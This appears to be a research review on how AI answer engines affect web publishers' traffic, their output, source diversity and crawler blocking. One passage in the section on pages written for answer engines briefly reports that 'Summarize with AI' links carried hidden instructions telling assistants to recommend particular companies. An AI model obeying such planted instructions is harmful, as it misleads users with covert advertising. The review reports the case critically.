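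AI Overviews alone probably didn't cause a 60 percent loss. Even if an overview appeared on every search that led to it, a typical site would lose only about 40 percent, the drop Agarwal and Sen measured. Small sites may lose more than the average site, and some of their readers may have moved to chatbots. Chartbeat's figures also have no comparison group to account for changes in Google's rankings.

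Axios doesn't say whether Chartbeat sorted publishers by size before or after the losses. A site that fell from 15,000 page views a day to 6,000 would start in the medium group and end in the small one. Sorting after the losses would move some of the sites that lost the most traffic into the small group and exaggerate the contrast with larger publishers.

Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, partly because people also reach news sites directly or click from one page to another within them. The article doesn't break that total down by publisher size, so small publishers could have lost much more of their audience. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' referrals, too few to make up for the loss.

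Those few referrals may also favour large publishers. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) used Semrush's traffic estimates for 8,082 news and media sites. In 2025, visits from organic search were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among about 175 sites (a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, of 0.0057). For five AI services (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Grok), the equivalent number ranged from 21 to 60 sites (HHIs of 0.0475 to 0.0166). The largest fifth of sites received roughly 95 percent of visits both from search and from the AI services, so the smallest news sites had little search traffic to lose.

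Shi and colleagues found the opposite, but both results could be right. Their household records include the shops and social networks that receive many of Google's clicks, while Zhou and colleagues cover only news and media. Semrush's estimates may also miss small flows of visitors, such as three visits a month from Claude to a local newspaper, which would make AI referrals look more concentrated than they are.

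### Closures

Published reports document few closures. UCLA Anderson Review cites a Bloomberg report that at least three businesses invited to a Google event for website creators in October 2024 have since shut down. Among larger companies, Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff after its organic search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025.

Case reports like these can show when a site's traffic fell, how it earned money and why its owners gave up, but not how common closures are, because reporters look for sites that have failed. Three closures would be a large share of 20 businesses but a tiny share of 2,000. The dates can also weaken the case against answer engines, since about two of the three years in Business Insider's figure came before AI Overviews launched in May 2024.

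Local newspapers were closing long before answer engines appeared. Rebuild Local News (2026), which campaigns for policies to support community news, told a US Senate committee that about 3,500 newspapers had disappeared in twenty years. To show that answer engines have added to such losses, researchers would need a list of websites from before May 2024, a measure of how often searches relevant to each site later triggered overviews, and a yearly check of which sites were still publishing.

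### Local news sources

Several audits have found few local outlets in AI answers, but the choice of questions explains some of these results. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026) dates the collection to 2024. Only about a fifth of the summaries linked to Australian media, and three of the seven prompts produced no Australian sources, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026).

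Copilot had suggested the prompts used in the audit, including "what are the top global news stories today". A foreign newspaper is a reasonable source for that question. The same problem weakens Koskie's finding that Australia's regions rarely came up, because a good answer about global news might not mention them. Still, the audit suggests that people who accept a chatbot's suggested questions will see little local news.

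*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When the models named a news outlet, they mostly named large national ones such as CBC News and The Globe and Mail, and almost never regional newspapers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa or Vancouver. However, all the stories came from national outlets, so regional papers had little chance to appear. The test also measured what models recall from training, not which pages an answer engine retrieves.

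Bridgman and Owen then turned web search on and asked about 140 recent articles. About half of the answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but most didn't name the outlet that had published the article. That omission probably hurts a little-known outlet more than a famous one, because readers who never see its name have no reason to go to it directly next time.

Some outlets are missing from answers because they block crawlers. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* describes an audit in which Copilot answered election questions in Swedish, for a user in Sweden, without citing any of the country's major commercial news outlets. The researchers attribute this to the publishers' robots.txt files. This can affect large outlets too. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the BBC, the UK's most popular news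 source, was missing entirely from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries.

Local stories could also reach readers as copies on networks such as MSN and Yahoo, which would hide the local outlet's contribution. This effect is probably not large. *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations*, by the marketing company BuzzStream, found that such copies made up 6.2 percent of citations to news.

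None of these audits focuses on questions that people need local journalism to answer, such as why a town's hospital is closing a ward. A suitable audit would collect several hundred such questions from many towns and, for each one, record the answer's sources and the ordinary search results. It would also check which local outlets blocked the engine's crawler. Researchers could then tell whether local outlets were missing from an answer because the engine selected other sources, because the outlets had blocked its crawler, or because none of them had covered the subject.

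### Minority languages

The language of a question affects how many sources an answer cites. *Sources of Truth* put the same three mental-health questions to AI products in seven languages. Answers cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had no source. Perplexity's average stayed between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so a sharp drop isn't inevitable.

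The audit also counted citations of websites with national addresses, such as those ending in ".jp" for Japan:

| Languages | Citations of national web addresses |
|---|---|
| Japanese and Spanish | 38.0% |
| Ukrainian and Hindi | 20.8% |
| Twi and Nepali | 3.3% |

*Sources of Truth* notes that counting national web addresses understates how well sources suit the reader. Many Spanish answers, for example, cited Spanish-language pages on US government sites. But a publisher in Mexico or Peru gains nothing from those citations. The audit also can't show whether engines missed good pages in Twi or found very few to cite.

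Answer engines can retrieve sources poorly even in a language with plenty of publishers. Search Engine Land's *What multilingual regions reveal about the future of AI search* reports that the same queries in Catalan and Spanish produced different sources in AI Overviews and ChatGPT, and attributes the difference to errors in identifying the language. In Canada, Bridgman and Owen found French-language outlets in only 10 percent of answers about French-language stories. But 81 percent of the French answers cited nothing, so roughly half of those with citations included a French-language outlet. Across both languages, 82 percent of answers cited nothing, so the main problem was a lack of citations in either language.

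### Political slant and reliability

Researchers have measured political slant far more often than dissent, and the two are different. A left-wing site may repeat what most scientists believe, while a politically neutral journal may publish the strongest objection to it. Dissent is well founded if specialists take its evidence or reasoning seriously, even if most of them disagree with it. Misinformation is false claims that good evidence already contradicts. Readers usually gain when an answer engine omits misinformation, but they lose something when it omits well-founded dissent.

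Zhou and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that scores news publishers for slant and factual reliability. They compared where search and the five AI services sent readers in 2025:

| | Organic search | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to sites rated high or very high for factual reporting | 55.3% | 61.5–70.9% |
| Visits to sites rated politically centrist | 31.2% | 53–66% |
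| Average slant, from −10 (left) to +10 (right) | −0.43 | −0.72 to −0.41 |
| Visits to newspapers | 23.6% | 6–13% |
| Visits to academic journals | 1.7% | 10–16% |
| Visits to organizations and foundations | 10.9% | 22–34% |

About 69 percent of visits from search went to sites left or right of centre, compared with only 34 to 47 percent of visits from AI services. These sites include moderate outlets, so the figures don't measure the loss of fringe opinion. The average slant of most AI services was still close to that of search, which is possible because an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing sites has the same average as a set of purely centrist ones.

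Much of the shift towards the centre may come from the larger share of visits that go to journals and institutions. People might use chatbots more for research and search engines more for daily news, in which case the difference depends on what people ask as well as which sources the services choose. Newspapers' share is also low partly because some of them block AI crawlers.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from the same organization but reached a different conclusion about quality. Google's AI search cited significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary results did, and fewer high-credibility ones. It also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. Aral and colleagues studied the links that Google displays, whereas Zhou and colleagues studied estimated visits from other services. The findings may differ because readers click on the more reputable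 links, or because the services differ.

Aral and colleagues used identical queries for both kinds of search, so their comparison is better evidence of how an engine selects sources. Both studies found a shift towards centrist sources. Neither shows what happened to well-founded dissent, because rating a whole publisher doesn't establish whether a particular article is right.

### How written answers treat disagreement

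An answer can omit a dissenting view even if it cites the pages that contain it. Suppose an engine retrieves ten pages about a medical treatment. Eight recommend it, and two describe evidence that it fails in older patients. A three-sentence answer might give only the recommendation and cite all ten pages. An audit of the citations would count all ten sources, even though the answer doesn't mention the evidence about older patients.

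Dissent can also go unread in ordinary search results, because few people open the lower links. Suppose 1,000 people search for the treatment and 20 open one of the two critical pages. If the same 1,000 people used an answer engine and a fifth of the answers mentioned the objection, it would appear on 200 screens. An engine that usually omits the objection could still show it to ten times as many people, though in much less detail.

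Kirsten and colleagues provide some evidence for the first possibility. They asked yes-or-no questions, then used a language model to label each generated answer and each of the top ten ordinary search results as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten results had the same label for only 16 percent of the questions. A generated answer replaces those ten results with a single response, although 26 percent of the answers were labeled mixed.

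The 16 percent figure can make disagreement look more common than it is. If each result had an 83 percent chance of matching the usual label, all ten would match only about 16 percent of the time, so a few mistaken labels or irrelevant extracts could produce the same figure. Some of the questions also had one correct answer, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, and a different answer to those was an error rather than dissent.

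Between 9 and 27 percent of the generated answers also changed label when the researchers repeated the question five minutes later, even with the models' randomness set as low as possible. One reader might therefore see an objection that another doesn't.

The closest test of whether answer engines include dissenting views is a study of Reddit Answers, which draws only on Reddit discussions. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions three times each and collected the full discussions behind the answers. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.53 percent of those the engine selected. Comments that Reddit marked as controversial also had about 26 percent lower odds of selection than others in the same discussion, after adjustment for score, position and length.

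People vote against jokes, insults and false claims as well as well-founded dissent, and the study doesn't separate these. Reddit's ordinary pages also tend to put popular comments first, so many readers would have missed the unpopular ones anyway. The study therefore shows that the engine carries over the community's preferences, but not how many dissenting views readers lose.

Goyal and colleagues also found less personal testimony in the engine's answers than in the quoted comments. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the words in the comments but 0.06 percent of those in the answers. This could weaken dissent that rests on experience. A patient's account of an unusual side effect is easier to weigh when readers can see that it comes from one patient.

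Better prompts might preserve more disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that automatic summaries of opinions can suppress minority views. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) made such summaries fairer by framing the prompt in terms of how frequent each opinion was, especially in larger models. The loss of minority views therefore depends partly on how companies design their products. But readers may not look for those views. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people using AI search asked for and read a narrower range of opinions than users of conventional search engines.

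No published audit appears to have tested whether answers drawn from the open web include the well-founded minority positions in their sources. To conduct one, specialists would choose some questions with a serious minority view and others that attract a popular falsehood. Researchers would give an engine the same ten pages each time but vary how many contained the minority view or the falsehood. They would then check whether the answer included it, described it accurately and indicated how well the evidence supported it. They would also need to show the answers to some people and ordinary search results to others, then ask both groups which positions they had encountered.

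## Whether people publish less

Losing readers may affect paid publishers and volunteers differently, so evidence about one group is a poor guide to the other.

A paid publisher has reason to write an article if it earns at least what it costs. Suppose a site has ideas for 100 articles that would earn $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $1,000, and each costs $200 to write. The site publishes the 81 that cover their cost. If lost visits cut the income from every article by 40 percent, 67 would still cover their cost, so output would fall by only 17 percent. If AI tools then cut the cost of writing each article to $120, the site would publish 81 again. Publishers could therefore lose a large share of their visits and still write almost as much as before, and the first articles they dropped would be those with the fewest expected readers.

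### Hiring and output at news sites

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) followed 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and ESPN. Its main comparisons run from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. Visits from search were stable in those months, and the sites' total traffic fell only modestly. The study therefore shows how publishers reacted to chatbots and the threat of losing readers, but not how they reacted to AI Overviews.

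Job advertisements suggest that publishers didn't single out their newsrooms for cuts. Advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles declined more slowly than those for other jobs, so their share of the total held steady or rose. Zhao and Berman also estimate that each publisher advertised 7.6 more editorial jobs a month, relative to other jobs, than before ChatGPT. That estimate compares changes in the number of advertisements instead of percentage changes. If a publisher's advertisements fell from 50 to 40 for other jobs and from ten to eight for editorial ones, the same method would show a relative gain of eight editorial jobs, although their share hadn't changed. The share is better evidence, but job advertisements can't show how many journalists a publisher dismissed.

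To measure output, the researchers examined the code of the publishers' web pages and compared it with that of 100 large retail sites:

| Element in the page code | Change relative to retail sites | Clear after adjusting for several tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Article and section tags | −31% | Borderline |
| Images, video and other media | +41% | No |
| Buttons and forms | +68% | Yes |
| Advertising and targeting code | +50% | Yes |

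An article tag marks a block of content on a page, so a redesign can change the number of tags without changing the number of articles. But Zhao and Berman also counted the distinct web addresses that the Internet Archive recorded for each site and found a moderate decrease in new article pages. Neither measure suggests that these publishers used AI to produce far more text.

Zhao and Berman conclude that publishers moved towards richer content that language models can't easily copy, but the table gives this only limited support. The clearest increases were in buttons and advertising code, which aren't journalism. The estimate for images and video is positive, but chance could explain it. The number of image addresses grew substantially, which is the best sign of a change in format. Publishers that added more images that adapt to different screens also had slightly better traffic, but with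 only 30 sites, this could easily have another cause, such as larger budgets.

### Staff cuts and sales

More recent evidence comes from individual companies. UCLA Anderson Review attributes the staff cuts at Business Insider to lost search traffic. It also reports that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic". Neither account includes an estimate of how many jobs or titles the companies would have kept if search traffic had not fallen. A company may also prefer to blame Google for cuts it would have made anyway.

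The sale of a publication doesn't necessarily reduce what people write, since the buyer may keep it going. The cuts at Business Insider are more likely to have reduced its output. Business Insider is one of the 30 sites in Zhao and Berman's study, but the cuts came after the period they compared and so don't conflict with their finding. A count of articles published since May 2024, comparing sites that depend heavily on search with sites that don't, would be much better evidence than either.

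### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The largest recorded fall in public writing is on Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer programming questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
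| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had more time to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions and treated beginners harshly. But that decline averaged only about 7 percent a year. If it had continued at that rate, the site would still have received about 80,000 questions in September 2026.

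The first studies tried to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Relative to these sites, weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 16 percent, and by about 25 percent after roughly five months. Questions alone fell less, by roughly 11 percent, and that result was only marginally significant.

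Burtch, Lee and Chen similarly found in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024) that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, while Reddit, a network of discussion forums, had no comparable decline, according to Zhang, Cui and Zhang's *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22 percent fewer answers from volunteers after ChatGPT's release than before it, though this comparison includes the decline that had already begun.

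The early estimates are open to doubt. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that an estimate based on comparing Stack Overflow with other websites also includes the effects of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. This is a serious objection to a precise figure such as 16 percent. It matters less for the later fall, because a problem specific to the site would have to explain why questions dropped by 99 percent in four years after declining slowly for eight.

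AI may still not have directly caused the whole fall. A question-and-answer site needs volunteer experts who check it regularly, and they have less reason to do so when few people ask questions. A moderate loss of questions to chatbots could have driven away these experts, making the site less useful and leading even fewer people to ask questions there.

Stack Overflow is an unusual example of lost visits reducing what people write, because many of its users created public text by asking for help. When they took their questions to a chatbot, the site lost both their visits and the questions they would have posted. Newspaper readers don't usually write the articles, so a newspaper that loses readers doesn't immediately publish less.

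### Easy and repeated questions

Losing questions would matter less if the missing ones were easy or already answered. Stack Overflow argues something similar in a reply to predictions of its demise, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company says that 64 percent of the developers it surveyed now visit less often for simple questions, and that developers report asking more advanced ones. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, but people who have abandoned the site were probably less likely to take part.

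Questions have become much harder on average. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. Basic questions fell from 33.5 to 6.7 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions also became more complex.

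A larger share of a much smaller total can still be a large loss. Applying these percentages to the site's monthly counts gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| Difficulty | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,600 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

These are rough estimates because the percentages come from Python questions, while the monthly counts cover every programming language. On these figures, nearly nine in ten of the lost questions were basic or intermediate, so the claim that most were fairly easy is right. Developers may be asking harder questions than they used to, but Stack Overflow also lost about six in seven of its advanced questions, so far fewer of them are asked in public.

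It is harder to establish whether the lost questions were repeats. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts received about as many positive and negative votes after ChatGPT's release as before. If ChatGPT had mainly replaced poor or duplicate posts, the average score of the remaining posts should have risen. However, their data end in June 2023, when the site was still getting most of the questions it had before.

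The subjects that declined better fit the idea that the lost questions were repetitive. Han and colleagues found that common topics lost share to rare ones, and that within common topics, basic and intermediate questions declined most clearly. Chatbots already had plenty of old answers to learn from in those areas, so another question about a standard Python loop may have added little. The tag for OpenAI's API, a subject with few earlier questions, rose from 0.008 to 0.150 percent of the total.

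Even a repeated question can be useful if the answer has changed. KIberblick notes that old threads carried comments warning that a solution no longer worked in a newer version of the software. A chatbot may give someone the new solution, but the conversation is private, so the next person can't find it there. AI companies may be able to learn from those conversations, but the knowledge would then be kept in one company's records and lost from the public web.

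Easy questions also brought in future contributors. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Du, Li and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. If fewer newcomers become regulars, the supply of answers could shrink years after the easy questions disappear.

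### More discussion on Reddit

Reddit lost far fewer contributors to chatbots, if it lost any. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computers, with 90 hobby communities. Relative to the hobby communities, the advice communities had 5.1 percent more posts between December 2022 and May 2023 than in the same months a year earlier. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

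Their study also shows how easily an older trend can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people identify strange objects, fell by 18 percent relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate for years.

AI Overviews may even have increased discussion on Reddit. Google doesn't let overviews cite communities with adult content, although those communities can appear in ordinary results, so Zhang and colleagues used them as a comparison group. They followed 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. There was no clear change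 in new posts, so overviews seem to have brought more people into existing discussions without prompting new ones.

Comments rose proportionally more in smaller communities, by about 56 percent in those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers compared with 10 percent in those with more than 12,385. Reading can therefore spread to less familiar communities even while it shifts towards one very large website.

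About a quarter of the estimated gain in comments comes from a fall in adult communities rather than a rise in general ones. Anything else that discouraged people from using adult communities, such as the introduction of age checks, would therefore inflate the estimate. So would any change that raised general communities in Google's ordinary results. Overviews plausibly increased comments, but 12 percent may be too high.

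### Why the two sites diverged

Burtch, Lee and Chen attribute the difference between Stack Overflow and Reddit to Reddit's stronger social ties. A programmer usually wants code that works, whether it comes from a person or a machine, but somebody who asks what it is like to live in Paris wants to hear from people who have lived there. Zhang and colleagues found that the increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experience as in those built around facts.

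The kind of content can't explain everything, however. Comments also rose in Reddit's factual communities, and the advice communities that Ibrahim and Zaki studied had no clear decline in posts even though chatbots can answer many of the questions there. Programmers may have switched to chatbots sooner because they could test the code immediately, whereas someone with a legal problem can't easily tell whether an answer is right.

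The two sites also faced different products. Early chatbots answered programming questions without linking to Stack Overflow, while overviews showed links to Reddit beside a short summary. The answer engine's design seems to matter, because the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, and the extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59 percent. If people can ask follow-up questions on Google, they have less reason to join a discussion elsewhere. Reddit's gains from overviews are therefore a poor guide to how it will fare as more people use AI Mode.

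### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia has lost visits from search, but there is little evidence that it has lost editors. The main study is *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* by Lyu and colleagues (2025). Zhao and Berman list it among studies that found reduced contributions to online communities, while Ibrahim and Zaki describe it as finding "bounded effects". Neither description supports the claim that people are abandoning Wikipedia as they have Stack Overflow.

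A fall in readers need not cause an equal fall in editing. Established editors may go straight to the articles they look after, so a loss of search traffic could reduce the number of new editors first and the number of edits much later. Researchers could test this by repeating Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's comparison of English, German and French articles, counting first-time editors instead of visits.

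### Photographers and AI training

Creators may also withdraw because they object to how AI companies use their work, even if they haven't lost an audience. Liu cites a study by Peukert and colleagues (2024) of photographers whose images a platform had put in an AI training dataset. These photographers left the platform at a higher rate and uploaded fewer pictures.

This is evidence that using people's work for training can reduce what they share publicly, though the photographers may have kept taking pictures and published them elsewhere. Writers could also react differently. A photographer may worry that an image generator will compete directly with their pictures, while a company that writes a guide to its own product may be pleased if a model learns from it. Photographers have some reason to fear competition. Liu also cites Goldberg and Lam (2026), who found that after a stock-image marketplace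 began accepting AI-generated images, sales of its other images fell by 28 percent.

### Pages written for answer engines

Publishers can also change what they write so that answer engines will use it, a practice marketers call generative engine optimization. *Position* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two parts to the process. The first is getting a page retrieved, often by writing many versions that match different ways of asking the same question. The second is influencing the answer once the engine has read the page. For instance, a chair manufacturer might publish separate pages on chairs for back pain, long hours and small offices, each recommending the same product.

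Academic researchers have tested changes to web pages such as adding statistics, citations and specialist terms. Most of these tests assume that the engine has already retrieved the page, and most use fixed collections of documents instead of the live web, so they may overstate how much a publisher can gain. Companies such as Profound and AirOps repeatedly ask live answer engines questions to see which brands and pages appear. Wen and colleagues, relying on the companies' own websites and blogs, report that these companies also use language models to write posts and reviews and distribute them on sites that the engines often cite, including Reddit.

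If answer engines cite Reddit discussions more often, marketers have more reason to join them, so some of the additional comments could be disguised advertising. Ibrahim and Zaki used software to look for AI-written text and found that it had increased no more in advice communities' comments than in hobby communities' comments. That is mildly reassuring, but people can write advertisements themselves, and marketers may target hobby communities just as heavily.

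Optimization can improve a page if the added statistics are accurate and the sources are good. It can also fill the web with near-identical pages or manipulate the engine's answers. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden instructions for assistants to recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which AI systems allegedly recommended fictitious or poor-quality products.

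The growth of this industry shows that companies will pay to appear in AI answers, but not how many pages they have rewritten. Researchers could estimate that by comparing archived versions of the same pages from before and after 2024. They would need to separate changes aimed at answer engines from ordinary search optimization, which encouraged publishers to write for machines long before chatbots could read their pages.

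## Which websites block AI crawlers, opt out or sell access

A publisher can keep writing while withholding its pages from AI companies. How many visitors it loses depends on which use it refuses. A crawler that only gathers training text sends no visitors, so blocking it should not reduce traffic at first, but a site that stays out of live answers loses the visits those answers would have sent.

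### The controls that Google offers

Google's single index for ordinary results and AI Overviews long made it hard to refuse one without the other. Liu lists four controls:

| Control | Available | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot, the search crawler, or tag pages "noindex" | Always | Yes | Pages leave the results, or stay without a description |
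| Remove snippets with a "nosnippet" tag | Always | Yes | Listings lose their text extract, which costs clicks |
| Block Google-Extended in robots.txt | Since September 2023 | No | None |
| Exclude the site in Search Console | Worldwide since August 31, 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Before 2026, a site could leave Google's AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic, and few did. Only 0.2 percent of the 3.3 million listings that Liu checked had no snippet. According to Search Engine Journal, Google-Extended covers the training of future Gemini models and the live answers of the Gemini chatbot, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode.

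The fourth control followed an order from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). On June 3, 2026, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) required Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google announced its new setting the same day in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and some UK sites could use it from June 17.

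Google's setting removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together. Google's *Search generative AI control* says the setting doesn't affect a site's ranking elsewhere or the training of models, so an owner who objects to training as well as to these features must also block Google-Extended. Owners can exclude a domain, a subdomain or a directory, but not a single page. Google must add page-level control by March 2027. It told the CMA that this was feasible but would take nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

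### Refusing training but not live answers

Some other AI companies use separate crawlers for training and for live answers, so a site can block one and allow the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most-visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6 percent fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5 percent fully blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Only 6.5 percent blocked ChatGPT-User, which opens pages at a user's request, and 6.0 percent blocked Perplexity's crawler. Some of these sites block almost every crawler, since 4.0 percent blocked even Googlebot.

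News publishers distinguish more sharply between training and search crawlers. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) compared how 9,611 news and media publishers treated the two types of crawler when both came from the same company. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, the share refusing training was 18 percentage points higher than the share refusing search. Among low-rated outlets, the difference was four points. Zhu attributes this to higher-rated publishers wanting to keep the visits that search may bring.

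Convenience also affects these choices. OpenAI named GPTBot in August 2023, which gave site owners an obvious crawler to block, and a gap then opened between how many sites refused training and how many refused search. The gap narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for many sites, introduced a one-click tool that blocks AI crawlers as a class. Some owners may therefore have refused to let their pages be used in live answers without considering what they would lose.

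A site that blocks GPTBot may still have its text used for training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, the training corpus could include text that ChatGPT-User fetched for those conversations.

### Blocking by reliable and unreliable sites

Many websites began to restrict AI crawlers in 2023. *Web Data Increasingly Off Limits* (Longpre et al., 2024) traces this change through an audit of 14,000 websites, including those behind C4, a training corpus that Google drew from Common Crawl. In April 2023, the largest news sites in C4 used robots.txt to restrict 3 percent of their tokens (words or pieces of words). A year later, they restricted 45 percent.

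Later studies found that reliable news sites block far more often than unreliable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. The three most direct comparisons are:

| Study | Crawlers counted | Reliable sites that block | Unreliable sites that block |
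|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | GPTBot | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Zhu | Any AI crawler | 47% | 8% |

The first two studies use the same organization's ratings, so their findings are not fully independent. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites of all kinds block more. A quarter of the thousand most-visited websites block GPTBot, compared with about a tenth of the top million. Part of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites may come from the bigger staffs and budgets of popular sites. But the gap grew quickly between September 2023 and May 2025, as the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent to nearly 60 percent while the share of misinformation sites doing so stayed below 10 percent.

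Counting robots.txt rules also makes misinformation sites look more open than they are. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the names of Anthropic's crawlers, 16.9 percent of reputable sites and 9.8 percent of misinformation sites blocked the requests. Fewer than 2 percent of the misinformation sites that blocked them had a matching rule in robots.txt. Their security software or hosting company may have blocked the crawlers for reasons unrelated to AI.

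A gap of this size could still change what a crawler collects if it obeys the blocks. Suppose it finds 900 pages from reliable outlets and 100 from unreliable ones. If 55 percent of the reliable pages and 4 percent of the unreliable ones are blocked, it collects 405 reliable pages and 96 unreliable ones, and the unreliable share rises from 10 to 19 percent. A company could reverse this by filtering, buying access or using copies made before the blocks.

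### Political balance in the training text

Outlets near the political centre are the most likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0 percent of neutral news outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. The gap between left and right depends on how political leaning is measured. When the researchers classified about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter, 18.5 percent of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning sites.

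The researchers then looked for a matching change in FineWeb, an English training corpus that the AI company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent of the total. Probably as a share of the text whose source the researchers could classify, text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. Elsewhere, the paper compares the years before and after 2023 and reports much larger increases of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right, which are hard to reconcile with the first set of figures.

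Bouchaud and Ramaciotti are right not to claim that blocking caused the shift. Partisan sites may have published more, and political news differed between 2020 and 2025. But the timing is consistent with blocking as a cause. In September 2022, before most of the blocking began, balanced and partisan sites blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same rate, about 3 percent.

FineWeb showed no fall in general quality. A model rated an average of 8.3 percent of its text as educational before 2022 and 9.7 percent afterwards. But more than a fifth of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the corpus, came from pages that websites had blocked Common Crawl from collecting by August 2025. Later crawls will miss new versions of those pages. Training experiments would have to test whether this makes models worse.

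### What blocking does to a site's traffic

Zhao and Berman found that large news sites lost about 7 percent of their visits in the six weeks after they first blocked an AI crawler. They compared these sites with others that had not yet blocked one or never did. Estimates of visits from Similarweb, Semrush and Comscore's household panel all fell by about the same amount, but only the Similarweb drop was clearly different from zero. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reported a 23.1 percent loss from an earlier draft, a figure the April 2026 version no longer supports.

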